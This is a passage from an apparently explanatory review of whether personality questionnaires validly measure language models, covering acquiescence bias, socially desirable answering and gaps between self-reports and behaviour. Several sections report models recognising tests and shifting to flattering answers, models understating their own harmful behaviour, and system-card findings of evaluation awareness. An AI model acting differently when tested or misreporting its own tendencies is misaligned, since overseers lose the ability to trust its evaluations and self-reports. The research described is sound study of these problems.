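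Across the 29 measures, the correlation between response orthogonality and the average inter-item correlation was −.95 in the models but only −.41 in people. On measures with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' average inter-item correlation was .61 and Cronbach's alpha was .85 to .96, which researchers would normally consider good or excellent. On balanced measures, the average correlation fell to about zero and alpha was sometimes negative, reaching −.52 on one task. Alpha can fall below zero because a balanced scale has more pairs of items with opposite keying than with the same keying. A balanced four-item scale, for example, has four opposite pairs and two matching ones.

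The pattern held under all ten prompting conditions tested, with correlations from −.83 to −.95. The conditions included showing the earlier items, reversing the order of the options, and reading the model's probabilities instead of its reply.

This is compatible with the alphas of .95 to .97 that Serapio-García and colleagues found for GPT-4o on the same, nearly balanced IPIP-NEO, because the two studies used different kinds of respondents. Serapio-García and colleagues simulated respondents by giving one model different self-descriptions, which created differences in the trait, while Meyer and colleagues tested 56 models without such descriptions.

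### How item selection can manufacture a profile

If a proportion p of the items is reverse-keyed, the model above predicts an average score of

θ + (1 − 2p)b.

Model B, with a trait level of 3.2 and a bias of 1.0, would score 4.2 if all the items were forward-keyed, 3.7 if a quarter were reverse-keyed, 3.2 if half were and 2.2 if all were. A researcher could report that it is very neurotic or fairly calm, depending on the items.

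The effect is stronger when a questionnaire covers several traits. For example, a model that is at the midpoint on every trait and has an agreement bias of 1.0 scores 4 on conscientiousness with forward-keyed items and 2 on neuroticism with reverse-keyed items, so it seems organised and calm. If the researcher switches the keying, it scores 2 and 4 and seems disorganised and anxious. This can happen unintentionally because established questionnaires differ in how many reverse-keyed items they have for each trait.

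Meyer and colleagues compared each model's profile from forward-keyed items with its profile from reverse-keyed items. This difference is twice the bias. Averaged over the measures with both kinds of item, the size of the bias was 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open-weight ones. Even the profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 differed substantially between the two kinds of item. The bias was larger on the risk measures (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30), perhaps because the training data contained more about personality tests.

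A balanced questionnaire removes this bias from the average score. Meyer and colleagues also suggest reversing the answer scale for half of the items. This would be easier than writing new items, but they haven't tested it.

### Do the questions measure the same thing in models?

A model's score means the same as a person's only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance, which balanced items don't guarantee. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) explain this property in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* with samples from Boston and San Francisco. People with the same level of extraversion should have the same chances of giving each answer in either city. If they don't, a difference between the cities' average scores may come from the questionnaire.

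Psychologists check whether scores reflect traits or habits of answering partly by using factor analysis, which estimates how strongly each item is related to, or "loads on", each underlying dimension. When people complete the 60-item BFI-2, the items form five fairly clean groups. An item about worry loads strongly on the same dimension as the other neuroticism items and weakly on the other four. Forward- and reverse-keyed items for the same trait load in opposite directions.

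Sühr and colleagues looked for the same structure in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. Like Serapio-García and colleagues, they simulated respondents using short descriptions such as "I am a vegan. I practice yoga daily." They used 100 respondents per model. The items did not form the five groups in any model's answers, whether they were asked in the same session or in separate ones. GPT-4's answers partly separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed items, but the other two models' answers mostly did not.

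A second analysis tested how well the five-factor structure found in people's answers fitted the models' answers. On one common index, where .95 or more is acceptable, the fit was .53 to .58 for GPT-4, .24 to .36 for GPT-3.5 and about .30 for Llama 2. People's answers to a different questionnaire scored only .71, so a low value alone does not distinguish models from people. A more detailed structure, with three subscales per trait and a separate factor for acquiescence, gave stronger evidence of a difference. Earlier research had found that it fitted people's answers acceptably or nearly so, but the software couldn't find a solution for the models' answers.

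Cronbach's alpha did not reveal these problems. It was at least .90 for GPT-4 and .70 for GPT-3.5, which is usually high enough for a scale to be considered reliable.

Sühr and colleagues also measured how far each model agreed with opposite statements on a 50-item questionnaire, and compared the results with answers from about a million people. Their measure is exactly twice b in Meyer and colleagues' formula. GPT-4 scored 0.6 (b = 0.3), higher than 89 per cent of people, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5 (b = 0.75).

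These models are old, and 100 respondents is a small sample for 60 items. A description that mentions only yoga and a marketing job gives little information about neuroticism, so the respondents may not have differed enough to reveal a structure.

In the much larger study *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) avoid some of these weaknesses by comparing real models. They gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. They had first assessed the content of five questionnaires and found that the original items, written for people, did not suit language models, but that items adapted for models could.

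Differences between models accounted for only 3 per cent of the total variance in scores. The five-factor structure failed here too. Four of the five traits correlated with one another at .92 or more, so a model's score on one of them closely predicted its scores on the other three.

Differences between models can be small and still come mostly from bias, so the figure of 3 per cent is compatible with the 81 to 90 per cent that Meyer and colleagues attribute to bias. The first figure is the share of all variation in scores that Zierahn and colleagues attribute to differences between models, while the second is a share of only those differences between models.

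The merging of four traits suggests that something more general than the Big Five affected the scores. Zierahn and colleagues compared base models with their post-trained versions and found that post-training had shifted the scores towards traits that people find desirable. If it shifted some models further than others, those models would score higher on all the desirable traits, which could produce such high correlations.

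### Flattering answers

Balanced items can't remove social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. Suppose a model always chooses the flattering answer, and so averages 1.8 on forward-keyed neuroticism items and 4.2 on reverse-keyed ones. The formulas give a trait level of 1.8 and a bias of zero, as they would for a model that really is calm. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that social desirability would count as trait variance in their analysis. So even the 10 to 19 per cent of the variance that they don't attribute to bias may not reflect personality.

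Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested for this bias by giving models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a new session for each batch. The questionnaire is obviously a personality test when a model sees twenty statements together, but is hard to identify from a single statement about parties. A stable trait should produce the same score either way. The table shows GPT-4's scores.

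| Trait | One item at a time | Twenty at a time | Change, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All five scores moved in the desirable direction, by an average of 1.2 standard deviations. A change that large would take a person from the middle of the population to about the 88th percentile.

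The other models changed in the same way but usually by less. Asking ten items at a time instead of one changed scores by an average of 0.71 points for GPT-4, 0.67 for Llama 3, 0.41 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.12 for Llama 2. Paraphrasing the items, shuffling them and changing the temperature made little difference.

Salecha and colleagues then tested whether acquiescence could explain the change. They rewrote every questionnaire item to be reverse-keyed, so that more agreement would make the models look worse. GPT-4's scores still moved in the desirable direction, by 0.37 points on average. This was about half the original change, so the wording of the items did matter.

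Batch size may also help explain why results differ between studies. Meyer and colleagues gave models one item per session, and the scores clustered around the middle of the trait scale, much as GPT-4's did here with single items. Many other studies report flattering profiles. *LLMs Aren't Human*, a review by Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), found that most studies reported high openness, conscientiousness and agreeableness and low neuroticism, whichever model they tested.

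### Recognising a test

Salecha and colleagues attribute the change to the models recognising a personality test. They showed models five random items and asked where the items came from. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 answered correctly more than 90 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for PaLM 2 and 45 per cent for GPT-3.5.

A larger batch also contains more of the model's own earlier answers, and the model might simply continue their pattern. To rule this out, the researchers told GPT-4 that it was taking a Big Five test and gave it a single item. Its scores changed about as much as when it was given five items without being told, so mentioning the test was enough to shift its answers.

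However, recognition doesn't determine the size of the shift. Claude 3 recognised the items far more often than GPT-3.5 did, but Claude 3 Haiku's scores changed by only 0.22 points, compared with 0.34 for GPT-3.5.

Models have also seen many of these tests before. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined whether models had memorised the items and scoring rules of well-known questionnaires, including the 44-item BFI, and whether they could aim for a particular score. Most showed signs of contamination. Rewording the items is only a partial remedy, because Salecha and colleagues' paraphrased items produced a similar shift.

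Newer models recognise tests that are much less obvious than a questionnaire. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), the safety report that accompanied the model, described cases in which the model's written reasoning discussed how someone would grade or reward it. OpenAI warned readers to interpret the model's good results alongside evidence that it can recognise evaluations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra (Mowshowitz lists the card's main findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

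Those reports concern safety evaluations, many of which imitate real work. They don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra answers personality items differently when it recognises them. But a model that can tell a realistic imitation of office work is a test will presumably also recognise "I worry about things", with a scale from 1 to 5, as a test item. Researchers should therefore assume that current models recognise when they are answering a questionnaire.

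A model can recognise a test without changing its answers, and people also know when they are filling in a questionnaire. To find out whether recognition affects the answers, researchers have to compare responses with and without the cues that reveal the test, as Salecha and colleagues did. This is becoming harder because, if a model nearly always suspects a test, researchers have no baseline without suspicion to compare with.

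Another approach is to make the flattering answer harder to find. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) describes a forced-choice questionnaire with 30 pairs of statements. Each pair covers two different traits, and a computer chose the pairs to match the statements' desirability as closely as possible. Even if a model recognises the test, neither answer is obviously better. Forced choice still has its usual drawback, which is that the scores mainly show which of a model's traits are stronger than the others.

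### Do small differences mean that models have no traits?

Meyer and colleagues included only ten proprietary models, too few to analyse separately, although these are the models most people use. The correlations between forward and reverse-keyed averages for these models were positive but weaker than those for the open-weight models, so the bias share of 81 to 90 per cent may not apply to them. Even with all 56 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval for agreeableness runs from .42 to .75, which means a bias share of 71 to 88 per cent. Models from the same family also resemble each other, so 56 models provide less information than 56 unrelated respondents would.

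The larger difficulty is that all these percentages describe differences between models. If every nurse on a hospital ward checked each dose twice, there would be no variance between them and a questionnaire about caution would not distinguish them, but they would all still be cautious and their patients would be safer for it. Similarly, if every model had an agreeableness of exactly 4.2 and their biases differed slightly, bias would account for 100 per cent of the variance between them, but they would all still describe themselves as agreeable.

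A tendency that all models share isn't a trait by Zhao and colleagues' definition, since it doesn't distinguish one model from another. It could still matter a great deal for safety. To detect it, researchers would have to look at the models' average scores and behaviour instead of the variance between models.

The personality scores also give little sign of strong shared tendencies, since most models that Meyer and colleagues tested scored close to the midpoint on all five traits. But a model that answers "4" to everything would also score at the midpoint of a balanced scale, so these scores are ambiguous. Meyer and colleagues warn against concluding that models have no dispositions. Many of the items, such as "I like to go to parties", make little sense for a language model, and better items might reveal differences that these miss.

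Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, found such differences with a simpler task. They had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting, concrete or moral each word is, and collected 74.9 million ratings. For each scale, they split a rating into five parts:

rating = overall average + the word's effect on all models + the model's general bias + the model's particular reaction to that word + noise.

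The fourth part, a model's repeatable reaction to a particular item, is the important one. For example, a model might rate "thunder" as more exciting than the other models do every time it is asked, even after allowing for its habit of giving high ratings. That difference is neither bias nor noise. Kriegmair and Wulff asked for each rating five times to separate such reactions from chance. The formula used by Meyer and colleagues has no term for them, so it would count them as noise.

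These reactions accounted for 16.9 per cent of the variance on average, ranging from 4.8 per cent for how pleasant a word is to 34.0 per cent for how masculine or feminine it is. In simulated data without any such reactions, the same analysis attributed less than 0.033 per cent of the variance to them. A model's unusual ratings on 13 of the scales also predicted its own unusual ratings on the remaining scale 1.7 to 3.4 times as well as they predicted those of other models.

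An average can hide such differences, as with the children's profiles in the summer-camp research. Two models could have the same average on every scale and still rate thousands of words differently. However, ratings of single words are only indirect evidence of behaviour, and Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences persist when the words appear in context and whether they predict anything the models do.

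## Do a model's answers about itself predict what it does?

This question can be about differences between models or changes within one model. The first is whether models that describe themselves as more cautious than others also act more cautiously. The second is whether a new setting or instruction that makes a model describe itself as more cautious also makes it act more cautiously.

The answers can differ. In this invented example, three models complete a caution questionnaire under two system prompts, and a researcher counts how often each model checks before deleting a file.

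| Model | Caution score, prompt 1 | Checks first, prompt 1 | Caution score, prompt 2 | Checks first, prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 25% | 2.4 | 15% |
| B | 3.0 | 55% | 3.4 | 45% |
| C | 4.0 | 85% | 4.4 | 75% |

The questionnaire ranks the three models correctly under either prompt, so a hospital could rely on the scores to choose between them. But the second prompt raises every model's score while making the models check less often. A developer who used the scores to judge whether that prompt had made model B safer would draw the wrong conclusion.

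### A test with four behavioural tasks

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) mainly studied changes within models. They began with questionnaires on the Big Five personality traits and on self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. Six small base models and their post-trained versions answered each item 27 times, across three system prompts and three temperatures.

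The post-trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic than the base models did. Their answers also varied 40 per cent less on the Big Five and 45 per cent less on self-regulation. In the post-trained versions, high self-regulation went with high conscientiousness and low neuroticism, as it does in people, while the base models showed only part of this pattern. Going by the questionnaires alone, post-training produced a more coherent personality.

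Han and colleagues then gave 12 post-trained models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, four tasks adapted from psychology:

- In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over. Good cards earn points and bad cards lose them, so turning over more cards means taking more risk.
- In an association test, the model matches words for two social groups, such as typically White and Black names, with words such as "good" and "bad". One-sided matches indicate bias.
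- In a calibration task, the model answers factual questions and rates its confidence, then rates it again on review. Han and colleagues treat a match between confidence and accuracy as one kind of honesty, and a match between the two ratings as another.
- In a conformity task, the model answers a moral dilemma, then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. Changing the answer counts as sycophancy.

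For each model, the study tested whether behaviour changed with self-reported traits, and whether it changed in the same direction as in people. In people, for example, higher agreeableness goes with more conformity. About 24 per cent of the associations were statistically significant, and 52 per cent of those matched the direction found in people, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

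The figure of 24 per cent is well above the 5 per cent expected by chance, which suggests that some of the answers and actions were related. However, repeated runs of one model aren't fully independent and can make associations look more certain than they are. The direction of the associations is also a problem, because if agreeableness goes with more sycophancy in one model and less in another, a developer can't use the score to predict the behaviour of a third.

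Larger models did somewhat better. Counting all associations, significant or not, the share that ran in the same direction as in humans was 43 to 50 per cent for the smaller Llama and Qwen models, 64 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 68 per cent for GPT-4o and 82 per cent for Qwen3 235B. Only Qwen3 235B's share was clearly above 50 per cent, and with 12 models, there is roughly a one-in-four chance that at least one would reach that level by luck.

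Han and colleagues also told the models to be agreeable, using three kinds of prompt, and tested how well a model's scores predicted whether it had been given the prompt. For self-reported agreeableness, the coefficient was 3.95, so a score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds that the prompt had been present by about 50. For sycophancy, the coefficient was 0.03, which multiplied the odds by only 1.03. Prompts that described the model as self-controlled similarly raised its self-regulation scores but had no significant effect on how it played the card game.

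### Is the Big Five too broad?

Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above about .20 with a specific act, so the failure might lie in the choice of questionnaire.

A weak correlation can't easily explain the whole result, though. If the true correlation were .20, a sample of 27 independent observations would show a correlation in the right direction about 84 per cent of the time, and most of the models were far below that. The comparison is rough, because the .20 describes differences between people, while Han and colleagues studied one model under different settings.

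Kocielnik and colleagues, a team with many of the same members, tested the objection directly by adding a questionnaire based on the Theory of Planned Behavior. The psychologist Icek Ajzen developed this theory to explain specific actions. According to it, the best predictor of an action is the intention to perform it, and three things shape that intention:

- attitude, or whether the person thinks the action is a good idea
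- subjective norm, or whether they think other people expect it of them
- perceived behavioural control, or whether they think they can do it

Planned-behaviour items name the action and its circumstances. A Big Five item might ask whether someone is cautious, while a planned-behaviour item asks whether they intend to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game. In people, intentions correlate with behaviour at about .47.

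Kocielnik and colleagues gave both questionnaires and the four tasks to 11 models. The planned-behaviour questionnaire had two versions for each task, describing opposite policies. For sycophancy, one version described relying on independent judgement and the other described deferring to others when uncertain. The two versions and 27 combinations of settings gave 54 conditions per model. The researchers did not instruct the models to act in line with their answers.

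In a shared session, the input for the task included the model's questionnaire answers. Separate sessions used the same settings but left those answers out. The table shows how strongly the planned-behaviour answers correlated with behaviour. The last two columns show how closely a model's answers, and its behaviour, matched between the two kinds of session.

| Task | Answers and behaviour, shared session | Answers and behaviour, separate sessions | Stability of answers | Stability of behaviour |
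|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .81 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .59 | −.02 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .23 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .52 | .98 |

In shared sessions, the average correlation over the first three tasks was .40, about as high as in people. The Big Five predicted almost nothing under the same conditions. Even the best trait for each of these tasks correlated with behaviour at only .06 or .07. Of 88 correlations with Big Five traits, three were significant, about as many as chance would produce, and only one of those was in the expected direction.

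The objection was therefore partly right, since specific questions can predict behaviour when broad ones don't. But only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link between answers and behaviour when the two were measured in separate sessions. Averaged over the tasks, with positive values meaning a link in the direction the theory predicts, the link fell from .75 to .65 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and rose from .38 to .66 for Llama 3.3 70B. For Qwen3 235B, which had stood out in the earlier study, it fell from .72 to −.14.

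### Priming or a common cause

Kocielnik and colleagues consider two explanations for a link between answers and behaviour. In context priming, the questionnaire itself changes the behaviour. For example, a model that has just answered questions about deferring to others still has that text in its input when the user disagrees with it. In the other explanation, a common cause, training has shaped both the answers and the behaviour, so they would be linked even if the model never saw the questionnaire before the task.

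Separate sessions help to tell these apart, because a link that depends on priming should disappear when the questionnaire is no longer in the input. The link for sycophancy disappeared. The models' answers stayed fairly similar, but their behaviour changed. In Qwen3 235B, the conditions in which the model gave way most after a questionnaire were generally those in which it gave way least without one (correlation −.96). Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 showed nearly the same reversal.

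This matters for safety testing. If a developer asks a model about independent judgement and then tests it for sycophancy in the same conversation, the model may resist pressure better than it will with real users, who don't start by asking such questions.

The links for honesty and implicit bias mostly survived, as they would if there were a common cause. However, the link for implicit bias is negative. A model made more stereotyped matches under settings where it stated a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training may change what models say about bias more than it changes their associations. The negative correlation was strongest in the two Claude models, at −.97 and −.95, and slight or absent in three others. A stable negative correlation can still help predict behaviour, but a developer who took the answers at face value would get the direction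 wrong.

Training could have affected both the answers and the behaviour, but so could the temperature or the system prompt, which were the same in the separate sessions. Kocielnik and colleagues describe the honesty result as provisional and did not examine the models' activations.

The researchers tried to strengthen the link between a model's answers about itself and its behaviour by giving each model 30 different characters to play. This made the answers more stable between sessions for three quarters of the model-task combinations. But none of the nine models without a clear link in separate sessions gained one, and the average correlation for honesty fell from .53 to .38.

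### Questions written for language models

Another objection is that human trait words may not suit language models. Models differ in how often they refuse harmless requests or add unwanted disclaimers, and the Big Five has no dimension for either. To address this, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about such behaviours for *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*.

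He gave each item to 25 models from 17 developers, 30 times per model and in a new session each time. Factor analysis of the 240 rating-scale items produced five dimensions:

- responsiveness: adapting to the user and engaging with the request
- deference: staying within the request and withholding judgement
- guardedness: caution and refusal of ambiguous requests
- boldness: originality, confidence and willingness to give opinions
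- verbosity: disclaimers, preambles and offers of further help

The questionnaire passed the usual internal checks. The same dimensions appeared in both halves of the data, and Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 for each. But the boldness and verbosity scales had few reverse-keyed items, so a tendency to agree with items regardless of their content could have raised their alphas.

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from every model. Three LLM judges rated all 2,500 replies on the five dimensions, and a panel of 151 people rated a sample of 300. Unlike the studies of card games and dilemmas, this one tested differences between models. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models.

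| Dimension | Self-report and people's ratings | Self-report and LLM judges | People's ratings and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Self-reports were almost unrelated to how people rated the same models. The evidence is clearest for guardedness, the trait on which people's ratings were most reliable and agreed best with the judges' ratings. Llama 4 Maverick's self-reported guardedness was slightly below the average model's, but people rated it nearly two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was two standard deviations below average, and people rated it slightly above average.

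Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of .40 between the questionnaire scores and people's ratings. Contreras estimated that the ratings had a reliability of only .31, so even a perfect questionnaire could correlate with them at no more than √.31, or about .56. The observed correlation was about 70 per cent of that limit. Still, self-reported verbosity hardly predicted the length of a model's replies (.12), and with 25 models the 95 per cent confidence interval for the .40 runs from −.18 to .70.

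Twenty-five models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation on any one dimension. Contreras estimates that reliably detecting a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The average correlation across dimensions, .09, is a more precise estimate, with an upper limit of .18.

Part of the problem seems to lie in the questionnaire answers themselves. Besides the rating-scale items, the questionnaire had 60 scenario items, in which the model chose one of four actions. Across models, scores from the two formats were essentially unrelated, with an average correlation of −.07. Ratings that don't predict which actions a model says it would choose are unlikely to predict how it behaves.

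### Agreement between self-reports and LLM judges

For responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at .53 with LLM judges' ratings but at only .18 with people's ratings of the same models. A researcher who used only LLM judges to save money would miss the weaker correlation and might conclude that the questionnaire was valid.

If the three measures agreed only because they all reflected one real quality, the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings should be at least .53 × .59, or about .31. The lower observed value suggests that the judges and the self-reports have something else in common. Contreras tested whether this was reply length, formatting or exclamation marks, but when these were held constant, the correlation between self-reports and judges rose to .67. One possible explanation is that post-training gave the tested models and the judges similar standards for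 how a helpful assistant sounds.

This evidence is suggestive at best. The difference between .53 and .18 was barely significant (p = .04) and was one test among many, and the shortfall from .31 could be due to chance. Noise in people's ratings also lowers their correlation with self-reports, but even after correction for noise, that correlation was only .26.

Using several judges wouldn't reveal a bias they all shared, but comparing a sample of their ratings with people's would, provided the comparison covers the quality being rated. On verbosity, for instance, the judges' ratings followed word count very closely (.87), while people's followed it only moderately (.44).

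### Sexism, racism and moral values

The same gap can appear with far more serious traits. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires about sexism, racism and moral values. The scores correlated with one another as they do in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (.47), and those that scored higher on valuing fairness tended to score lower on hostility to women (−.37).

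Jung and colleagues then compared the scores with the models' behaviour on three ordinary tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to American cities, and giving advice on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores correlated weakly or negatively with behaviour. On sexism and racism, the models with the most biased output tended to get the least biased scores.

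Jung and colleagues suggest that the questionnaires are too obvious. A statement such as "Women are too easily offended" can trigger a model's trained habit of rejecting prejudice, but a request for a reference letter does not. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score but often used words about warmth and kindness in letters for women, a pattern that earlier research links to discrimination in hiring.

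The behavioural measures also have weaknesses. For housing, Jung and colleagues rated each neighbourhood on income, employment and similar indicators, and calculated how much better the recommendations for white users were. This gap grew steadily with size in the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest. Larger models may be more biased, but they have probably also learned more about American neighbourhoods. A model with no information about the neighbourhoods would recommend them at random and seem fair, which could explain why the small Gemma 3 1B had a gap of only 0.01.

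The measure of sexism has a different flaw: its published list of "communal" words includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so letters about women may seem more communal partly because of pronouns. The comparison also covers only 16 models, since one couldn't follow the task instructions, and with so few, a correlation has to reach about ±.50 to be significant. The safest conclusion is that low scores on these questionnaires are not evidence of fair behaviour.

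### Comparing answers with writing and advice

A model could also prioritise different values in its questionnaire answers than in its writing. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) examined this in eight open-weight models. The study used 104 real requests for help or advice, each with five possible replies. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. The researchers labelled a reply as agreeable if agreeable people tended to rate it as similar to their own thinking.

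Song and colleagues calculated the probability each model assigned to each reply, then ranked ten values and five personality traits by the probability of the matching replies. They compared these rankings with those from standard questionnaires.

| Comparison | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two questionnaires about values | .74 |
| Two questionnaires about personality | .77 |
| Replies and the two values questionnaires | .31 and .28 |
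| Replies and the two personality questionnaires | .26 and .11 |

Results from the questionnaires mostly matched each other, but matched the replies much less. Results for single models varied widely, partly because a ranking of five traits contains little information. On one personality questionnaire, the correlation was .90 for Qwen3 235B and −.50 for Gemma 3 27B.

The questionnaires may agree so well because the models can tell what each item is meant to measure. Song and colleagues tested whether they could. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored .69 to .83 for questionnaire items and .09 for the replies. The researchers then rewrote the questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious. "Is talkative", for instance, became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. In the personality questionnaire, the share of variation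 explained by the intended trait fell from 49 to 24 per cent. In the values questionnaire, it fell from 53 to 43 per cent, which could have been chance.

At least some of the consistency in a model's answers probably comes from recognising related items. A model can answer "is talkative" and "is outgoing" alike because it treats them as questions about the same thing, regardless of how it behaves in conversation.

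Demographic roles had a similar effect. When a prompt described the model as, say, young or right-wing, its questionnaire answers generally shifted in the direction European survey data suggest. The probabilities of its replies also shifted, but in directions unrelated to the survey data.

The replies are a less precise measure than the questionnaires, which would lower the correlations even if the models were perfectly consistent. They are also fixed texts, and a model might never write any of them. But the method worked for people, whose questionnaire answers predicted which replies they identified with.

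Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, let 25 models write their own replies instead. They turned questionnaire items into more than 2,000 situations in which a user needs advice, and an LLM judge recorded which of two actions each model recommended. The models' self-reports were again poor predictors of what they recommended. For example, many models agreed that people should think before acting but often recommended the impulsive option.

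### Measuring the size of the gap

A correlation doesn't show whether two scores are at the same level. If every model rated its own anxiety two points too low, the ratings could still correlate perfectly with behaviour. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in level between models' self-reports and their decisions.

The researchers wrote short decision tasks, each meant to measure one narrow part of a Big Five trait, such as sociability or anxiety. Chinese volunteers completed the tasks and a personality questionnaire. After three rounds of revision, the researchers kept 11 tasks on which the volunteers' decisions correlated significantly with their questionnaire scores. The correlations ranged from .21 to .54, but may be somewhat too high because the researchers selected the tasks for showing a correlation.

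In each task, the model gives a number from 0 to 99, such as how much extra it would pay for something, and then explains its choice. An LLM judge scores the response on a trait from 1 to 5, and the researchers adjust these decision scores to match the spread of human scores. The gap is the average squared difference between the self-reported and decision scores over the five traits. A one-point difference on every trait would give a gap of 1.

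The gap for people was 0.445. Eleven of the 14 models had a larger gap, and the largest were 2.170 for MiniMax M2.5 and 1.834 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3 1.7B, a tiny model, had the smallest gap, 0.189, but it scored close to the middle of the scale on most traits in both tests. A small gap can therefore mean that a model has no clear tendencies to report.

Thirteen models described themselves as less neurotic than their decisions suggested. GLM-5 rated its neuroticism at 1.08, almost the minimum, but its decisions scored 3.39. People's two scores differed by only 0.08.

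In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) found that models also understate their harmful behaviour. The study asked models to predict how often they would do things such as give in to a mistaken user, then compared the predictions with their behaviour in tests under many conditions. Models predicted lower rates when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. The predictions correlated at only .04 with the actual rates, or .24 when the model saw the exact test questions.

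Erratic behaviour can't fully explain the gaps between what models say about themselves and what they do. In *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), self-reports differed from behaviour in concrete scenarios by an average of 22.7 percentage points, even though two halves of the scenarios gave almost identical behavioural profiles (split-half consistency of .93).

Yang and colleagues also assigned characters to the models, with each trait set to 4 or 2. In 12 of the 14 models, the decisions were further from the assigned levels than the self-reports were. But the characters still influenced decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6's decision scores were 0.54 points from the assigned levels on average, and would have been about 1.05 points away without a character. This is a stronger effect than Han and colleagues found for sycophancy. The tasks here were closer to the assigned traits, and the judge also saw the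 model's explanation, where the model could mention its character.

In a final experiment, the model had to state its traits, identify which ones mattered in the situation, and plan a consistent action before deciding. This reduced the average gap between self-description and behaviour by 21 per cent and narrowed it in 12 of the 13 models. In Kocielnik and colleagues' terms, this is deliberate priming, because the model's behaviour moves closer to its self-description when that description is already in its context.

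In this study, the LLM judge's scores on 200 responses were nearly always within one point of the typical human rating. This close agreement doesn't contradict Contreras's warning, because the judge here applied detailed scoring rules to single decisions, while his judges rated broad qualities such as responsiveness, and he compared averages for whole models.

### What the designs can and can't settle together

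In several of these studies, questionnaire answers looked orderly on their own, but their link to behaviour was weak, unstable or reversed. All four studies that assigned models characters or demographic roles found that these changed the models' answers more predictably than their behaviour. Self-reports were also weakly linked to behaviour in logs of AI agents at work. But the studies' main figures measure different things, as the table shows.

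| Study | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | Answers and four tasks, within each of 12 models | 52% of significant links had the human direction |
| Kocielnik and colleagues | Specific intentions and the same kinds of task, within each of 11 models | From .53 to −.66 in separate sessions, depending on the task |
| Contreras | Answers and people's ratings, across 25 models | Average correlation of .09 |
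| Jung and colleagues | Answers and three kinds of work, across 16 models | Weak or negative correlations |
| Song and colleagues | Rankings of values or traits, within each of 8 models | Average correlations of .11 to .31 |
| Yang and colleagues | Levels of answers and decisions in 14 models | Gap larger than people's in 11 models |

The .53 describes how a model's answers and behaviour change together across settings, while the .09 describes differences between models, so the two figures don't show that honesty is about six times as predictable as the behaviours Contreras studied. The gap that Yang and colleagues measured cannot be converted into a correlation.

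The researchers also disagree about whether self-reports help in choosing between models. Kocielnik and colleagues note that models with higher self-reports tended to show more of the behaviour, and they recommend using self-reports to help choose a model. Contreras and Jung found almost no such link. The difference may come from the questions, since intentions about a particular card game are much more specific than general statements about caution or prejudice. To settle this, researchers would need to ask many more models specific questions, then observe the models' ordinary work in separate sessions.

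## Can a model have knowledge of its own tendencies?

Suppose a chatbot describes itself as careful with other people's files, and its logs show that it is. The description is true, but it could have come about by any of three routes:

- Repetition: training text described this model, or AI assistants in general, as careful, and the model reproduces the description.
- Inference: the model draws the conclusion from evidence that an outsider could also use, such as its earlier replies in the session.
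- Privileged access: the answer depends on the model's own dispositions in a way that makes it more reliable than an outsider's guess from the same evidence.

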